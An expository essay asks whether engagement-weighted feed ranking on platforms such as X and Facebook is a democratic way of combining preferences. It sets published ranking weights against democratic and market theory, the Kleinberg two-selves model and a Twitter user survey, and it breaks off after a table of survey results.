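# Is engagement-weighted ranking a democratic way of combining preferences?

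## How does engagement-weighted ranking work, and why has it been called democratic?

Most large social media platforms use engagement-weighted ranking to order the posts in a feed. Engagement means measurable actions on content, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The platform estimates how likely a person is to take each action on each post it might show them. It then multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

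Defenders of these feeds often compare them to elections, with each click as a vote and the feed as the result. The comparison began with web search in the early 2000s, and writers have since applied it to upvoting sites, Facebook and social media in general. How accurate the comparison is depends on what a platform counts and how it counts.

### From candidate posts to a score

A feed needs some order because hardly anyone reads all of it. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 percent of the posts in their feeds, a figure the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Narayanan writes that a company may want advertising revenue, contented users or some civic good, but it can't use these goals directly to choose which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody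 can measure how such a small decision affects those goals in the long run. Platforms use engagement as a proxy because they can see immediately whether a user responds to each post.

X, the platform formerly called Twitter, has published much of its code, which makes it the easiest case to follow. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language news report, X builds its "For You" feed afresh at each request. One component fetches recent posts from accounts that the user follows. Two others search the rest of the platform and cut millions of candidates down to a small set. Filters drop duplicates, posts that the user has already seen, posts more than 48 hours old and posts from accounts that the user has blocked. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, then estimates the probability that this user will like each remaining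 post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, report it, and so on through a long list of actions. The score combines these estimates:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is an item that might appear in their feed, and $a$ ranges over the kinds of action the platform tracks. $P(a \mid u,i)$ is the estimated probability that $u$ takes action $a$ on seeing $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight the platform chooses for that action. Unwelcome responses, such as reports, have negative weights. For viewing time, an expected duration replaces the probability. According to Narayanan, YouTube ranks mainly by expected watch time. Before 2012 it ranked by click-through rate, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site.

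Suppose a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. A user has a 0.20 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it, so A scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.30. For post B the chances are 0.05 and 0.04, so B scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 0.45. B ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like A. With a reply weight of 5 the two posts would tie, and with any lower weight A would rank first. The user's predicted chances of liking and replying are the same in all three cases, so the order depends on the weights as well as the predictions.

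### The weights at Facebook and X

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) to its like button. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, reports that from 2017 Facebook's ranking formula treated each of these reactions as worth five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that picking an emoji takes an extra step and so signals a stronger emotional impression than a like.

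In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its ranking around what it called "meaningful social interactions", which Narayanan describes as a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. Facebook wanted to favour posts from friends, family and groups over those from the pages of media outlets, politicians and celebrities. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, wrote in a 2021 article, reprinted by SmartCompany, that the change cut the time people spent on the site by 50 million hours a day. "Maximising engagement" is therefore an imprecise description of what these formulas do, because a platform can set the weights to favour one kind of engagement at the expense of another.

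The angry reaction caused the most trouble. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* recounts that internal research in 2018 found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, low-quality civic news and toxic content. Surveys also showed that users disliked seeing the angry face on their own posts. Facebook reduced the reaction's weight and eventually set it to zero. The importance of this episode is easily overstated. A Cato Institute commentary pointed out that the multiplier had applied to all the reactions, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love moved far more posts up the feed. Still, the case makes the comparison with voting harder to sustain, because an angry face can mean "I hate this post" or "I share your anger at what it describes", and the formula credited the post with five likes either way.

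In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula. It released the weights separately. Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the weights were not in the code because engineers adjust them too often. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* lists 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with and about −369 for a report.

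When X published new code in January 2026, it left out the weights. Readers could tell that a block counts against a post and a reply counts for it, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* complained that they could not tell how strongly. X restored the weights on 13 August 2026 and said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair" (quoted in Hutchinson (2026), *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from around the start of December, still finds the weights there, though some have changed. The table compares the August figures from Antipov with the December figures from Mick, and converts each into likes.

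| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | In likes | Weight, December 2026 | In likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.708 | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 40 | 20 | 28.2 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −62.4 | −31.2 | −44.1 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 | −55.72 | −78.7 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −117.6 | −58.8 | −83.1 |
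| Report | −234 | −468 | −234 | −330.5 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight would double every score. This makes the raw weights easy to misread. The "not interested" weight has climbed steadily since August, as Mick says, but the like weight has climbed faster, so one "not interested" now offsets fewer likes than it did in the summer. An ordinary reply had a weight of 5 in August, ten times that of a like, which is the ratio in the example of posts A and B. In 2023 a reply had 27 times the weight of a like.

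After the August release, many people made a more serious mistake by reading the weights as points for actual actions, so that one report would cancel out 468 likes. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) likewise gave replies and quotes about five points "per action". X had by then added a clarification to the code, on 14 August, that each weight multiplies the probability that the viewer will take that action. The sum does not count past likes or reports. Antipov relays X's explanation that the average chance of a report is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so on average the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds (468 divided by 1,000).

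A like on X affects ranking less directly than a ballot affects an election. It becomes part of the data from which a model learns to forecast behaviour, and the ranking counts those forecasts. According to X's comments in the code, a person's reaction mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave similarly. A negative reaction affects ranking only if the post reached that person in the home feed, so a group that gathers in a chat and reports a post through a direct link should have little effect.

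X also adjusts the ranking after computing the sum. In the August configuration, it multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It reduced the score of each further post by the same author, to as little as a quarter of its original value, and then reordered the list so that neighbouring posts were less similar. It lifted some posts by little-known authors to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. Mick reports that by December X was also labelling posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to such posts do not count. Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force because one switch was missing from the public code.

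### How clicks came to be called votes

The voting comparison started with links. Google put "Democracy on the web works" on the list of company principles that it first wrote when it was a few years old. Google's *Ten things we know to be true* explains that PageRank, the company's method of rating pages by the links that lead to them, analyses which sites other pages have "voted" the best sources of information, and calls each new site "another vote to be counted". (The same paragraph mentions more than 200 signals besides.)

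The computer scientist Edward Felten argued for the slogan in Princeton CITP's *Googlocracy in Action*, responding to complaints about "Google-bombing", in which web authors coordinated their links so that, for instance, an insulting phrase would bring up a politician's page. Felten replied that the system was working as it should, because "Google is a voting scheme" in which web authors vote by linking and may cast their votes as they please. He conceded that such a scheme would sometimes get things wrong, as democracies do, and claimed only that it gave a pretty good answer nearly every time.

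Readers raised objections in the comments that still hold up. One wrote that only time, energy and money limit the number of links a person can make, which is closer to "one dollar, one vote". Another said that democracy must have some connection to governance, and a third that nobody outside Google knew how it counted. Felten answered that his point had been descriptive: Google does use a voting scheme, and a search engine with different counting rules would still be a "Googlocracy". That answer is consistent, but if every rule that counts links qualifies, "Googlocracy" means only that links are counted. That does not support the post's other suggestion, that outsiders have no business complaining about the outcome.

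Upvoting sites are closer to a ballot. On Slashdot, a technology news site, users vote one another's comments up or down, and the votes decide how prominent a comment is. When X released its code in August 2026, a commenter under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* complained that Slashdot's own algorithm created echo chambers. "You know that you are the 'Slashdot algorithm,' right?" another user replied. A third objected to the word "you", saying that organised groups now cast so many of the downvotes. Still, a Slashdot vote is a deliberate judgement of the comment, which a click on a headline may not be.

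Clegg made a milder claim for Facebook in his article, calling the feed "a dynamic partnership between people and algorithms". He compared ranking to a couple's dinner, for which one partner picks the ingredients at the shop and the other decides what to cook. He wrote that there are "billions of front pages", each shaped by one user's friends, choices and habits, rather than a single one that an editor chooses for millions. Clegg did not call this democracy. He said outright that Facebook's decision makers set the parameters, and he asked for rules agreed by democratically elected institutions. People who cite the partnership as evidence of popular control tend to leave those passages out.

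A later essay, *You Hate the Algorithm. That's the Point*, from about December 2025, says that social media algorithms are "just counting votes", and that every click, like, share and second of watch time is a vote. It argues that markets, elections and feeds all turn preferences into outcomes, so anyone who believes in democracy has to accept what the feed shows, including outrage. The essay applies this argument only to platforms that don't interfere. Once a company suppresses some content or promotes "authoritative sources", its algorithm becomes an editor instead of a voting machine. By that standard, X's feed is already partly edited, because it discounts posts from strangers and helps small authors. The condition is also harder to meet than the essay allows, because even a platform that never adjusted a score would have to decide how many likes a reply is worth.

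Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, expressed a different democratic hope about the 2026 code release. In a TechCrunch interview quoted by Slashdot, he said the company would consider code changes submitted by outsiders, and imagined an algorithm that was "by the public" as well as visible to it. Coleman was talking about who writes the rule, which is separate from the essay's concern with whose behaviour the rule counts, and a platform could open either to the public without the other.

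### Three claims in one

The idea behind the word "vote" is preference aggregation, a term from economics and political theory for combining many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. Elections do this, as do auctions and film ratings in their own ways. The statement that engagement-weighted ranking is a democratic form of preference aggregation combines three claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

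One reason engagement-weighted ranking has been called democratic is that clicks express preferences. Economists call preferences inferred from what people do revealed preferences, and those people report when asked stated preferences. Engagement is evidence of revealed preferences, and platforms have good reason to value it. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Instagram, call engagement "among the most direct forms of input" that users give about what they want to see in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*. They also acknowledge that people sometimes like a post just to show a friend they have seen it. So platforms also use surveys. Facebook asks users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube asks them to rate videos from one to five stars. The answers can differ from what the clicks suggest. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction,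 and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for them.

Another claim is that the ranking aggregates these preferences, which requires more than using them as data. A shop that studies its customers' habits to decide where to put the sweets uses a lot of information about what people do, but nobody would call the layout of the shelves their joint choice. To count as aggregation, the ranking should depend on what people want in some regular way, so that a post ranks higher when people want it more.

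The comparison with markets in *You Hate the Algorithm* weakens the last claim, that the aggregation is democratic. A market combines preferences, but it gives more say to people with more money, which elections are supposed to prevent. "Preferences go in, outcomes come out" describes both, so fitting that description does not make a system democratic.

Whether the ranking is democratic also depends largely on whether everyone gets the same one. Google, as Felten's post describes it, counted everyone's links to produce one order of pages for the public, and Slashdot's marks likewise apply to a discussion that all its readers share. In a feed, each user $u$ gets a separate list. Suppose there are three readers and two posts. For Ana and for Ben, post A scores 0.5 and post B scores 0.3; for Chloe, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.4. A public ranking that added up the scores would give A 1.1 and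 B 1.0, so all three readers would see A first and Chloe would be outvoted. In a personalised feed, Ana and Ben see A first and Chloe sees B first. Nobody is outvoted, because the three haven't made a decision together. What Ana and Ben do can still affect Chloe's feed, but only by changing the model's predictions about Chloe.

Real platforms mix the two. According to Arcamona and colleagues, Instagram's Explore page gives weight to how many other users like and share a post and how quickly they do so, while its Stories tray relies more on a user's own history with close friends. A like on Instagram may therefore help a post rank higher for strangers, or do little more than keep a friend near the front of one person's tray.

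## What would make a way of combining preferences democratic?

A personalised feed can put Chloe's favourite post at the top of her screen without outvoting anyone. On some theories of democracy, that makes the feed better than an election, while on others it shows that the two have little in common. Under some theories, whether a procedure is democratic depends on how it counts preferences. Under others, it depends on how people came to hold those preferences, or on who controls the procedure. Some economists have also argued that ordinary shopping is democratic, which is the view closest to the defence of clicks as votes.

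### Counting everyone equally

On the aggregative view, democracy combines individual preferences into a collective decision, giving each person equal weight. A ranking meets this standard if it depends on what people prefer and counts everyone's preferences equally, whatever their reasons for holding them. Bassan's *Algorithmic Personalization Features and Democratic Values* quotes Giles Howdle's description of such theories as "vote-centric", meaning that a vote is enough to make a result legitimate.

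An aggregative theorist doesn't have to believe that counting preferences uncovers a public will. The American economist James Buchanan wrote in 1954 that voting and the market both rest on a philosophy that "presumes no social utility" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). The blog comments that democracy exists to give each individual a say, since there is no "will of the people" to discover. This view answers the criticism that feeds fail to find the order the public really wants, because elections don't find one either. But it also makes equality harder to give up, because if there is no independently right answer, the only reason to accept a result is that the count was fair.

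Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, works out what a liberal theory of democracy would allow. Under this theory, citizens may read whatever they like as long as they know enough to vote when an election comes. Nobody has a right to an audience, so a recommender may favour the most popular ideas, provided that nobody deliberately excludes an opinion and the system serves what users want without misreading or manipulating them. This argument defends engagement-weighted ranking as compatible with democracy, but it doesn't show that the ranking is itself democratic.

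### Reasons before votes

Deliberative theorists think that preferences should decide public questions only after people have had a chance to hear reasons for changing them. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks much of this exchange of reasons happens in the "informal public sphere", meaning discussion outside formal politics. On a 2009 panel with Edward Felten, the political philosopher Joshua Cohen described an ideal public discussion in which people reason with one another, have equal and cheap access to high-quality information, and have equal opportunities to influence others.

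Cohen didn't think the internet failed this standard in every respect. Information had become much easier to get. Only 10 to 15 percent of the links on conservative blogs led to liberal blogs, and vice versa, but there was no evidence yet that this separation was growing. Cohen worried most that newspapers were losing the income that paid for investigative reporting. Facebook and Twitter were still too new for serious analysis, so we can infer little from these verdicts about today's feeds. The standard still applies to them reasonably well. A ranking should show people arguments they hadn't asked for and give an unknown author with a good argument some chance of finding readers.

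Diaz (2008), in *Through the Google Goggles*, used the deliberative view to answer Felten's "Googlocracy". Diaz objects that Felten confused democratic government with democratic discussion. A majority may decide which policy becomes law, but it doesn't follow that people should hear mainly the majority's views beforehand. A vote is worth respecting partly because the voters knew the alternatives. Diaz cites a test in which Susan Gerhart searched for five topics, each with a controversy she knew the web covered well. For three of them (distance learning, Albert Einstein and Belize), the results showed little of the controversy. The test shows that ranking pages by counting links can leave out what a voter would need to know, but five hand-picked topics can't show how often this happens.

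Counting links also changes which links people make, because readers find the pages that a search engine places high, link to them, and so push them higher. In a computer simulation that Diaz cites, a new page took 66 times longer to become popular under a search engine that strongly favoured well-linked pages than under random surfing. A similar worry applies to preferences. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, lists cases in which Sunstein thought a government might be justified in trying to influence what people want. One is addiction, where past consumption produces the preference. If a feed creates some of the habits that it later counts, the count partly measures the feed's own influence.

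### Who stands above whom

In a passage in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen also doubts that parties will submit to joint reasoning when they have the power to walk away easily from its results. A firm that can move its investment elsewhere has little reason to argue seriously with its workers about labour standards. A platform is in a similar position with its users, because it can listen to their arguments about the ranking and then leave it unchanged.

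Some philosophers focus on this inequality, and their arguments for democracy are not about giving people what they want. Thomas Christiano argues that people who disagree about justice can publicly treat one another as equals only if each has an equal say in the decisions that bind them all, and can see that this is so. Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters because it keeps some people from becoming the social superiors of others.

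Suppose an engineer had a flawless model of everybody's preferences and arranged every feed to match. The feeds would largely meet the aggregative standard. On Kolodny's view, something would still be wrong, because users would get what they want only as long as the engineer chose to give it to them. So even perfect prediction can't meet Kolodny's standard by itself.

In *Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits*, on the Blog of the APA, Ted Lechterman applies a standard of this kind to technology firms. He holds that democracy requires major social conditions to come from collectively authorised procedures in which each affected person has a fair opportunity for informed influence. Amazon's customers can rate products, complain and boycott, but they can't vote on the company's decisions. A star rating expresses a preference that the firm may well act on, but the customer has no authority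 over how the firm uses it.

Lechterman largely accepts that private associations don't normally have to run themselves democratically. A chess club can have an unelected president, and a recipe site can sort its recipes however it likes. The demand for democracy grows as a company gains control over things that everyone shares. Lechterman's example is that the more Facebook and Twitter become gatekeepers of public debate, the more important it is that people can challenge their policies on access and content moderation. So a ranking can be undemocratic without being unjust. But if someone defends a ranking as democratic, it should be judged by democratic standards even if the company is private.

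The political scientist Robert Dahl broke democracy down into criteria that are easier to check. Besides equal votes, he asked for effective participation, meaning that people have adequate and equal opportunities to make their preferences known. He also asked for enlightened understanding, meaning that people have a chance to work out which choice would serve their interests, and for popular control of the agenda, meaning that they decide which questions come up for decision. On X, the company controls the agenda by selecting candidate posts and choosing which reactions count. A user who doesn't know the weights also lacks some of the understanding Dahl had in mind. Dahl meant the criteria as ideals that no country fully meets, so a ranking should be judged by how far it falls short of them and whether elections come closer.

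### A democracy of pennies

Proponents of the market view reject much of this. They hold that people govern an economy by what they buy, and do so better than voters govern a state. The idea is older than its usual name, "consumer sovereignty", which the economist W. H. Hutt coined in 1936, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty*. It still has followers. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2026) is a passage from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises that begins "The market is a democracy."

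Mises made the case at length in *Human Action*. He argued that consumers direct the economy, even though business owners appear to, because a firm that ignores what buyers want loses money and eventually goes bankrupt. Other writers had called the market a democracy in which every penny is a ballot. Mises thought this understated the power the market gives consumers, because in an election only the votes for the winning side shape policy, whereas in a market "no vote is cast in vain". For example, publishers print detective stories for the majority and lyrical poetry for the few, and bakers make bread for healthy people and for those on special diets.

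A defender of feeds can use nearly all of this to make a serious argument. A person who loves medieval locks can have a feed full of them without persuading anybody else. If democracy is about people getting what they choose, a personalised feed does better than a parliament.

The standard objection is that rich people cast more votes. Mises conceded this but answered that the inequality comes from earlier voting, since in a pure market economy people become and stay rich only by serving consumers well. His answer explains where a fortune came from, but the present votes are still unequal, whereas a politician who served the public well last term gets no extra ballots at the next election.

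Clicking takes attention rather than money, which helps the market argument in one respect, because waking hours are spread far more evenly than incomes. But people have very different amounts of spare time. Mises's answer, that people earn their larger share by serving others, doesn't work here, because users don't earn their spare time by serving other users.

Users also have less control over a platform that depends on their attention than Mises's consumers have over producers. Mises's consumers direct producers by withholding money. On a platform funded by advertising, the advertisers pay, and users can withhold only their attention, which the platform sells to advertisers. Leaving is also hard because, as Lechterman notes, a platform becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. Mises allowed one exception to consumers' control, monopoly prices. A free feed charges users nothing,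 but a platform that people can't easily leave could take its monopoly profit through more advertisements or a worse ranking.

At its strongest, the market argument shows that a platform with real competitors will tend to supply what holds people's attention, including that of small minorities, but it doesn't show that people have an equal say in anything.

### Buying, voting and clicking

Buchanan admired markets but didn't accept that a purchase is a kind of vote. Buchanan (1954), in *Vote et marché*, the French translation of "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market", compares voting and buying from the chooser's position and finds six differences. "One dollar, one vote" covers only one of them, unequal power. The table adds a click in a personalised feed to Buchanan's six-point comparison.

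| | Ballot | Purchase | Click in a personalised feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chooser know what the act will bring about? | No, it depends on other voters | Yes, the buyer gets the goods | In part: the post opens, but the effect on later feeds is unknown |
| Does it feel like choosing for a group? | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Who carries the responsibility? | All voters share it, and anyone can abstain | The buyer, who also bears the cost | The user, at the cost of a few seconds |
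| What are the options like? | Usually one excludes the others | More of one thing means a little less of another | More of one kind of post means fewer of another |
| Can others overrule the choice? | Yes | Not directly | Not directly |
| How is power distributed? | Equally, at least in theory | Unequally, with income | Unequally, with activity |

A click is much closer to a purchase than to a ballot. The most important row is the one on choosing for a group. Buchanan's voter may support the prohibition of alcohol and still visit a bootlegger without feeling inconsistent, because the ballot concerns the rules everyone should live under, while the visit concerns only what he drinks that night. In another of Buchanan's examples, a man puts up a billboard to advertise his goods and votes to ban billboards. He may think the ban is better for the community, or he may do better himself if his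 competitors also have to take theirs down.

Both cases have close parallels online. A user may open every post about a celebrity quarrel and still vote for a feed with fewer of them. An author who writes posts to attract replies because rival authors do may welcome a rule that stops them all from doing it. So even if a click were perfect evidence of what someone wants to read next, it could be poor evidence of how that person wants posts ranked for everyone.

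Buchanan thought that markets encourage more careful choices than elections, because buyers bear the cost and know what they will get. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2014) reprints an English text in which responsibility falls entirely on the buyer and "there can be no abstention". Clicks have only part of this advantage. It is hard to abstain on a platform that counts viewing time, since even pausing over a post is a signal. But a person who clicks on a headline gives up almost nothing and hasn't yet seen the article, so they have much less reason than a buyer to think hard about the choice.

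Buchanan concluded that the market does better on individual freedom and consistency, while voting may bring out more concern for the general interest and can give people equal power. He was wary of the point about the general interest, because voters who seem public-spirited may just have failed to consider what would be given up. He held that people should decide by voting which method to use for which matter. Even on this market-friendly view, a click-driven feed could be defended as the public's choice only if the public had chosen it by some means other than clicks.

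### Consumers and citizens

Sunstein made a similar distinction for the internet. *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein 2001) defines consumer sovereignty as people's freedom to obtain whatever they want, and calls it a worthy ideal for many purposes. According to a 2017 New Statesman review, Sunstein contrasts it with political sovereignty, which takes account of what society as a whole needs. The legal scholar L. A. Powe, in *Disease and Cure?*, says more bluntly that citizens have duties and consumers have wants.

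Sunstein argues that a varied society needs people to come across material they wouldn't have chosen and to have some experiences in common. A perfectly personalised newspaper, the "Daily Me", would provide neither. Diaz makes the opposite complaint, that a single public ranking by popularity can bury minority views. Giving each reader a separate ranking can leave citizens with nothing in common to discuss, so a platform that fixes one problem may make the other worse.

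The law professor Anupam Chander, in *Whose Republic?*, replied that the internet gives minorities fuller citizenship. One of Sunstein's own figures lends this some support. More than half of the ten television programmes most popular with African-American viewers were among the ten least popular with white viewers. A single schedule chosen by majority taste would have given everyone a shared experience, but hardly on equal terms.

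Sunstein's distinction establishes that people can be satisfied with their news as consumers without having expressed a view on it as citizens. It doesn't prove that a democratic ranking must show people news they don't want, since citizens could debate the matter and vote to keep their Daily Me. Modern feeds may not even fully deliver consumer sovereignty, because the readers Sunstein described picked their own topics. Helberger separates recommendations that users select themselves from those that a media company infers from their data, and a feed that ranks by predicted clicks is the second kind.

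### Weaker meanings, and cultural democracy

People often call a technology democratic when they mean only that it is open to all. Cohen recalls that Mitch Kapor, who wrote about technology in the early 1990s, hoped it would be as easy to provide a service on the network as to use one. Social media platforms have come fairly close to this. Diaz quotes the physicist Albert-László Barabási, who granted that everyone may publish on the web and then asked, "But will anybody notice?" Openness concerns who may post, and a platform would be just as open if it sorted posts by date or at random, so openness can't make one ranking more democratic than another.

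"Democratic" can also just mean popular. In that sense a list of bestselling novels is democratic, and the claim that feeds are democratic is trivially true, since ranking by predicted engagement favours whatever people are expected to engage with. Neither this meaning nor the previous one is substantial enough to test.

Cultural democracy is a more serious candidate. Gingerich, in *Is Spotify Bad for Democracy?*, uses the term for democratic participation in shaping the ways of life, tastes and ideas of the good that circulate in a society. The jokes people tell and the music they like also affect how they live, though parliaments have little to do with either. Gingerich adopts the legal scholar Jack Balkin's demand that everyone, not only an elite, should have "a fair chance to participate in the production of culture". People who are open to others' influence but have none in return don't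 have an equal part in deciding how to live.

This idea fits feeds unusually well because it doesn't require a collective decision. A feed that shows Ana, Ben and Chloe different orders could still be culturally democratic if each had a fair chance of reaching the others. Gingerich grants that recommendation platforms probably help in some ways, but argues that they tend to entrench existing tastes, whereas a democratic culture needs frequent and spontaneous encounters with unfamiliar things. That argument rests on assumptions about how platforms make money and how people use them, so it may hold for only some platforms. Whether people have a fair chance of influence is easier to examine, since researchers can measure how often newcomers reach an audience.

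### Five tests

Democratic theorists disagree about which of the following criteria matters most. A ranking can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, and even a mass election wouldn't clearly meet all of them.

1. Preferences as inputs. Does the ranking depend on what people want, or on behaviour that may have other causes? Even the market view needs this.
2. A defensible counting rule. Is there a good reason, apart from the platform's revenue, to combine the inputs in this way? Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, supplies formal criteria.
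3. Equal influence. Do people have roughly the same power over what others see? Aggregative theories ask this about those who react to posts, and cultural democracy asks it about authors as well.
4. Independent judgement. Do people react on the basis of adequate information and their own reasons, or mostly to what the ranking has already made prominent? This is what remains of the deliberative standard when no discussion takes place.
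5. Public control of the rule. Can the people who live with the ranking find out how it works and change it, through a procedure that treats them as equals? Christiano, Kolodny and Dahl would insist on this, and Buchanan's argument about the ballot box leads to the same place.

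## Do clicks show what people want?

A feed can combine people's preferences only if the platform can find out what they are, and platforms do this mainly by watching what people do. Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, describes an analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms. The researchers measured engagement, so the "preference" in the headline is an inference from it. A platform makes the same inference whenever it treats a click as a request for more.

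The argument for treating clicks as evidence of what people want is that people choose what to open. Suppose Ana saw thirty posts, all equally easy to open, and freely chose the one about a celebrity quarrel. By this reasoning, she must have wanted that one most. Economists have traditionally trusted this kind of evidence more than surveys, because people's answers can fail to predict their behaviour and may reflect what they think the questioner wants to hear.

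The argument holds only if Ana's preferences are stable. If she wanted the post at noon and wished ten minutes later that she hadn't opened it, she had two conflicting preferences, and the click doesn't show which should count.

Ana's clicks also show what she wants only if she knows her options. She saw only the headlines of thirty articles, which the platform had picked. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, measured subjects' preferences and then had them choose from options that a personalised algorithm had arranged. Subjects chose options with a higher expected value when the algorithm served only their interests. So what people choose depends partly on who arranged the list, even when their preferences are already known.

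Finally, the choice has to be deliberate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) classes clicks, reactions and reshares as effortless, and lists clicks, likes, comments and viewing time as ambiguous. It lists even purchases and follows as ambiguous, since people buy on impulse and follow accounts they dislike to monitor them.

### Two selves and one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from how much the guest has eaten, and a well-meaning host who guesses wrong will make things worse.

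Their model turns this into mathematics. A user views posts one at a time and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen. If it likes the post, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Only when the impulsive self is uninterested does the reflective self get to decide. Four quantities describe the situation:

- $\bar{v}$ is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it still wants to read.
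- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- $q$ is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- $p$ is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A visit then has a wanted part and an overrun. The wanted part lasts $1/(1-q)$ posts on average, and each post brings a net gain of $\bar{v}-W$. During the overrun, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. This lasts $p/(1-p)$ posts on average, and each one costs $W$, because the user gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. The expected benefit $S$ and the expected session length $T$ are therefore

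$$E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The reflective self can foresee that the user will stay on the app longer than intended. It decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, and the platform makes its posts steadily more moreish without improving them.

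| Moreishness $p$ | Posts viewed per visit | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Engagement doubles while the benefit falls to zero, and then the user quits "cold turkey". Now suppose the platform leaves $p$ at zero and makes its posts interesting for longer, so that $q$ rises from 0.8 to 0.875. The average visit again grows from five posts to eight, but the benefit rises from 5 to 8 instead of falling to 2. An experiment that measures only session length gives the same result in both cases.

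The platform in the model goes wrong even though its only aim is to make its users happy, because it infers their preferences from their behaviour. A charity that built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would make the same mistake if it had the same data.

Moreish posts may also be more enjoyable, so they aren't always bad for the user. Suppose that $\bar{v}$ rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in $p$. The benefit then climbs from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5. After that it declines, reaching zero when $p$ is about 0.9, although the average visit has grown to more than 13 posts. Engagement is a good guide to the benefit only up to a point, which a platform can't identify from engagement alone.

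The model shows that users can engage more without benefiting more, but not how often this happens. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume whose preferences count, by treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Finding out whether anything similar happens on a real feed requires asking its users.

### What 806 Twitter users said about their own feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted the kinds of tweets that the platform's algorithm picked for them. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension copied the first ten tweets that the algorithm had picked for each person and covered the page so that the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers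 fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. They then showed the person both sets, mixed in random order, and asked whether each tweet's author was angry, how the tweet made the person feel, and whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it.

Earlier researchers had found that angry posts get more engagement, but people might simply follow angry accounts. The comparison with the chronological tweets addresses this objection because the chronological set already reflected whom each person followed. The question about wanting similar tweets addresses the possibility that users like the angriest posts from the accounts they follow but have no way to ask for them.

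The results below are differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, measured in standard deviations (SD), which describe how widely answers spread. By a common convention, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one.

| Measure | Algorithm compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| User wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| User wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
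| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |

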